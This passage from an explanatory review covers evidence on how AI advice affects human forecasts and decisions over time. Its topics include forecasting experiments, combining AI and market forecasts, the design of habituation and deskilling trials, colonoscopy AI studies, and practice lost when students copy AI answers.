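The Bitcoin question strongly influenced the result. Many participants gave answers that were far too low, and some may have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. Users of the poor assistant gave a median answer about 100,000 times higher, which was closer to the truth. Without this question, errors were 41% lower with the good assistant and 29% lower with the poor one, and the good assistant's lead was statistically significant. But the researchers decided to try leaving it out only after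 seeing the results. The experiment also had only six questions, so even with hundreds of participants, it is weak evidence about which assistant would help more on a new question.

If a poor adviser also helps, the adviser's accuracy cannot explain all the benefit. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing a forecast in numerical terms made people think harder. Alternatively, even a bad forecast may have told people roughly how large the answer should be. The poor assistant provided information, so it was not a placebo adviser of the kind described earlier. Giving another group a version of GPT-4 Turbo that discussed the questions without giving numbers would help to separate the two explanations. Every participant had an AI assistant, so the experiment can't show that any of the assistants was better than none, although the researchers think the assistants are unlikely to have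 done harm.

Advice can also affect a crowd differently from its members. The average or median of many forecasts is often accurate because individual errors cancel out, but they cancel less if everyone consults the same source, a risk that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises. Schoenegger and colleagues tested for this by taking each group's median forecast on every question. Across all six questions, the poor assistant's group had the most accurate medians. Without the Bitcoin question, its users had smaller individual errors than the control group (0.47 against 0.67), but the error of their median forecasts was nearly twice as large (0.28 against 0.15). This would be expected if the assistant pulled everyone in the same wrong direction. An organisation that pools its staff's forecasts should measure how advice changes both the pooled forecast and the individual ones.

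### When managers override the software

In many companies, software forecasts how much of each product customers will buy, and a demand planner then adjusts the figure. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied when these adjustments helped. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often harmed it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

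One explanation for the effect of size is that planners make large changes when they have information the software lacks. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 1,000 units, but the planner has heard that a customer who usually buys 300 has left, and cuts the forecast to 700. If sales turn out to be 720, the change reduces the error from 280 to 20. A planner who raises the forecast to 1,020 because business seems good can reduce the error by at most 20 units, and will increase it by 20 if sales are below 1,000.

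Fildes and colleagues attribute the directional pattern to optimism. Some planners may also raise forecasts on purpose because they prefer unsold stock to empty shelves. That would make the forecasts less accurate but not necessarily make the company's decisions worse.

The results suggest that planners should leave the software's forecast alone unless they have a specific reason to change it. A company could test this by blocking small adjustments for a random selection of products. Making the small adjustments larger, with no information behind them, would do more damage.

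Sales are a less reliable test of forecasts than interest rates, because a shop can't sell what it didn't order. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study in which AI support made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also lowered sales, which measuring forecast accuracy alone would not have shown.

### Where AI forecasters stand in 2026

ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters still had a modest lead, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters made their predictions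 in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares constantly improving AI with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids the problem by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is like giving the correct answer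 a 70% chance when the other team gives it 57%, while a 0.26-point lead is like 70% against 69.8%.

Prediction markets are harder for language models to beat than crowds of volunteers. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a constantly updated estimate of the event's probability. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of many language models had about twice the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, of a market. An earlier study found a similar average indistinguishable from a human crowd's, but the volunteers in that crowd each answered once, whereas traders can respond to news and to one another.

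ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets and supplies a recent market price with each. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and that none clearly beat it after accounting for the number of comparisons. This was a hard standard because that price was ten days newer than the one supplied. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the older price. Like the demand planners, many AI systems may have changed a good forecast without good enough reason.

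A decision often depends on a conditional forecast, such as what will happen to sales if a company raises its prices. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are also harder to score, because if the company keeps its prices the same, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. This is another case of the selective labels problem.

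### Consulting an AI or averaging with it

A person can look at an AI's forecast and decide how to use it, or make a forecast without seeing it and have a formula combine the two.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, tested the first approach in a pilot study with 30 questions from a real-money prediction market. Participants worked in teams of three, but each gave their own forecast:

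| Forecaster | Participants | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned through the question with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI scored about 0.136 on average, only slightly better than people without it and much worse than AI alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% every time.

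The nine people who reasoned with the AI scored better than the models did alone, though the difference from the models' average was not statistically significant. Ming sorted participants into these styles afterwards, and those nine also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. The study therefore can't show that other people would do as well if they copied the style. Teammates may also have influenced one another's forecasts, which would leave fewer independent results than participants.

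In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked managers, investors and AI models to predict, while fundraising was still under way, which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The best investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45 with the final result, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best AI's had 0.74. Combining the two rankings with a simple formula gave 0.67, better than the investor alone but worse than the AI alone.

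That result is unsurprising when a simple combination gives a weak forecaster a large say. Tiwari and colleagues show how to choose a better weight. They start with an existing forecast, such as a market price, and move it part of the way towards the AI's. Their formula for the best distance to move can be rearranged as:

weight on the AI = ½ + (market's Brier score − AI's Brier score) ÷ (2 × average squared gap between their forecasts)

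Suppose the market scores 0.080, the AI scores 0.100 and the average squared gap is 0.030. The best weight on the AI is then one-sixth:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.1000 |
| Equal average | 0.0825 |
| Market alone | 0.0800 |
| One-sixth AI, five-sixths market | 0.0792 |

The equal average is worse than the market, but the weighted average is slightly better, even though the AI is the weaker forecaster. If the AI scored 0.110 with the same gap, the best weight would be zero.

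In practice, someone has to estimate the weights from past questions. Tiwari and colleagues did this with four language models and existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, after a correction for those forecasts' past errors. Adding the models to the existing forecasts still improved the score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The models contributed more where a market had few traders or a crowd had few members.

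The models' contribution roughly halved when they saw the existing forecast before making their own. This is a reason to collect forecasts separately and combine them afterwards. People may also contribute less independent information when they see an AI's forecast first, although this experiment tested only models.

Formulas with weights learned from past results therefore have the better record, but none of these studies compared a formula with people consulting the same AI on the same questions. Researchers could make that comparison by recording each person's forecast, showing them the AI's and letting them revise their own. They could then compare the accuracy of the revised forecast with that of a formula that combined the person's first forecast with the AI's, using weights set on earlier questions.

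## Does the effect change as people keep using the advice?

The effect of AI advice may change as people keep using it. They may learn when to trust the AI, stop checking it or start ignoring it, and their unassisted judgement may change too. A single average over all of a trial's cases hides these changes. Researchers looked for them in only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed.

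### Four effects of the same advice

Wang and Baiocchi compare people at the same point, such as their 100th case, after different histories of advice. In an invented example:

| Advice on cases 1–99 | Advice on case 100 | Accuracy on case 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 76% |
| Yes | No | 66% |

These four figures give four effects:

| Effect | What it measures | In the example |
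|---|---|---|
| Total | Always having advice, compared with never having it | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Immediate | Having advice for the first time, compared with never having it | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | Having had advice all along, compared with having it for the first time | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Skilling | Losing advice after having had it, compared with never having had it | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The first-time users' 80% cancels out when we add the immediate and habituation effects, so:

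total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

In the example, the advice helps at first but loses some of its value with use. If the habituation effect were −12 instead of −4, the total effect would be −2, and a hospital that relied on a short trial would adopt a harmful tool. The benefit may fade because people begin to accept everything the AI recommends, or because they tire of it and begin to ignore it. Researchers can't tell these causes apart from the signs of the effects, but they could by measuring how often people follow good and bad advice. Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular retraining, or showing advice only when it is most likely to help.

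The immediate effect can also be negative and the habituation effect positive. Suppose the immediate effect is −5 because an unfamiliar display distracts people, and the habituation effect is +12 because they learn to use it. The total effect is then +7, but someone who ran only a short trial would reject the tool. In that case, people should practise before they use the advice on real cases, or the designers should make the display easier to learn.

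People gain experience and their mix of cases changes even without advice, so comparing someone's first and hundredth assisted cases would not isolate the effect of getting used to the advice. In Virginia, for instance, the influence of risk scores faded over time, which could reflect habituation or some other change in the courts.

### When one person has both kinds of case

In a trial randomised by case, each person gets advice on some cases and not on others. The spillover described earlier can make the advice look more or less useful than it would be if people got it on every case.

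Wang and Baiocchi work out the size of the error in a simple model of growing automation bias. Each case has two possible answers, and the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The more advice people have had, the more often they agree with the AI. If they get advice on every case, their rate of agreement after long use is *b* higher than at first use. In a trial that gives advice on a share *p* of cases, it rises by only *p* × *b*.

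The next table uses *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, with invented starting rates of agreement:

| Advice so far | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 56% |
| First use | 70% | 62% |
| Long use on half of cases | 80% | 68% |
| Long use on every case | 90% | 74% |

A trial that mixes the two kinds of case equally would find a benefit of 12 points (68 − 56), when constant advice would bring 18 (74 − 56). In general, the long-run error in the trial's estimate is:

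error = −(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)*b*

With *p* = 0.5, this is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6 points too low.

Growing automation bias can improve accuracy. If people go along with the AI in 100 cases where they would once have disagreed, and the AI is right in 80 of them, they gain 80 right answers and lose 20. The net gain is 60 right answers, or 0.6 per case, which equals 2*a* − 1 when *a* is 0.8.

This depends on the model's assumption that people are as likely to agree with the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. Real people usually know something about the case, so they are more likely to agree when the AI is right. In the earlier thousand-case example, the AI was also right 80% of the time overall, but in only 240 of the 380 disagreements. If the person switched to the AI's answer in a random 100 of those disagreements, they would correct 63 answers and spoil 37, a net gain of only 26. If the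 person were more accurate than the AI, growing agreement would lower their accuracy, and the trial would make the advice look better than it is.

Wang and Baiocchi also model two other kinds of change. If people learn to follow good advice more often and bad advice less often, by 20 points each, the same trial understates the long-run benefit by 10 points. If they instead lose faith in the AI as they see it make mistakes, the trial overstates the benefit, because people who see half as much advice also see half as many mistakes.

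### How a trial's design can change its result

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that a trial's design affects how much people respond to advice. It considers judges who follow a risk score more often if they see it in more cases, and less often if it flags too many people as high risk or makes too many visible mistakes. Researchers affect these three factors when they choose the share of cases with a score, the threshold for "high risk" and the algorithm.

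Suppose that always following a score would raise the share of defendants detained by 10 points. When judges disagree with the score, they follow it 40% of the time if they have rarely seen it and 80% of the time if they see it in every case. In a trial where two judges each see the score in half their cases, both follow it 60% of the time, and the measured increase is 6 points. In a trial where one judge always sees it and the other never does, the measured increase is 8 points, even if the same defendants have scores in both trials.

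Raji and Liu simulated such changes with data from the Wisconsin bail trial, which they describe as having a single judge. When they changed how the scores were shared among simulated judges, the estimated effect changed up to tenfold for non-white women but barely changed for white men. They wrote the judges' habits into the simulation, so the results show how much design could matter if judges behave this way, but not whether real judges do.

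The trial provides little evidence on whether the effect changes with continued use. Imai and colleagues tested whether a score in one case affected decisions in others and found no sign of it. But Raji and Liu point out that the test changed only the order of the assisted cases, not their share, so it could not detect how a judge responds to seeing scores half the time.

### Staggering when advice starts and stops

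To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double-wedge" trial. Some people always have advice, some never do, and the rest either gain it or lose it at randomly assigned times. An ordinary stepped-wedge trial staggers only the introduction of advice.

At the 100th case, such a trial would include all four histories in the first table. Researchers could measure the immediate effect by comparing people who gain advice at that case with people who have not yet had any. They could measure the skilling effect by comparing people who lose advice at that case with the same group who have not yet had any.

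The drawback is that few people start or stop at any one time. In the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median number of decisions per person was 28. If people can start or stop at any of 28 decisions, the trial needs 56 people just to put one in each group. Using only a few starting and stopping times would make the groups larger, but would show less about when behaviour changes.

Even for the total effect, removing the error from mixed cases may not be worth the loss of precision. Wang and Baiocchi compared the double wedge with randomising by case in simulations of growing automation bias:

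| Growth in agreement (*b*) | People needed before the double wedge is more accurate |
|---|---|
| 20 points | About 175 |
| 10 points | About 833 |
| 5 points | About 3,678 |

The median trial had 89. Researchers who want only the total effect could instead run a parallel trial randomised by person, which avoids the error and uses everyone in the comparison. But that design can't separate the immediate effect from habituation, or show what happens when the advice stops. The double wedge also assumes that the algorithm doesn't change during the trial, but commercial language models often do.

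### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on or off. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

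| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The table also shows how a trial that mixes assisted and unassisted cases could mislead. Someone who saw only the later period would credit the AI with a gain of about 3 points, but detection with AI was about 3 points lower than detection in the earlier period. Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some published trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because working with it had made doctors worse without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the unassisted doctors in those trials had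 used AI.

Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Zhou notes that the study did not record examination times. Either explanation could account for the low detection rate with AI as well as without it.

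The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. Rates also fell the most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. Comparing these centres with others that had not introduced AI would have helped to rule out national changes, such as the suspension, as the cause.

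Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. If so, reminding them to search carefully might help more than retraining them.

### Later colonoscopy studies

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Two other studies followed doctors for longer and found no decline.

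Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
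|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. They appeared to keep some of that gain afterwards, but the remaining gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from a fall of roughly 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the study can't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland.

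*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve in examinations without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. The high detectors may have learned from the AI's marks or improved through ordinary practice. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but warns that developers of the AI system were among the researchers.

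AI may help people more while they are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could explain the difference.

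### Answers, hints and missed practice

Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence that AI help can leave people worse at working alone, at least for a few minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of problems, with or without help from GPT-5. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

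| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The rule and an attention check together removed 43 of 163 people without AI and 6 of 191 with it, which probably left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before anyone could use the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also became small enough that it could be due to chance.

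In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

These participants may have missed practice rather than lost skill, because people without AI practised on every problem while many of those with AI copied the answers. The skilling effect counts both, since it compares people who have had advice with people who have worked alone. Missed practice matters most for trainees, while experienced doctors have more skill to lose. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, so they don't know whether the effect lasts or builds up over months.

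A high-school mathematics experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues supports the idea that the form of help matters. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) reports that students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam, taken without the chatbot, than students who had practised alone. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

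Advice on decisions is often more like an answer than a hint, but the few studies of decisions do not consistently find a loss of skill. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they made a series of linked decisions, but detected neither learning nor loss afterwards. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged whether news items were true before, during and after talking to an AI, in sessions spread over four weeks. They were more accurate with the AI, but their accuracy on new items immediately after the conversations fell from week to week. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so tiredness, boredom or harder items could also explain the decline.
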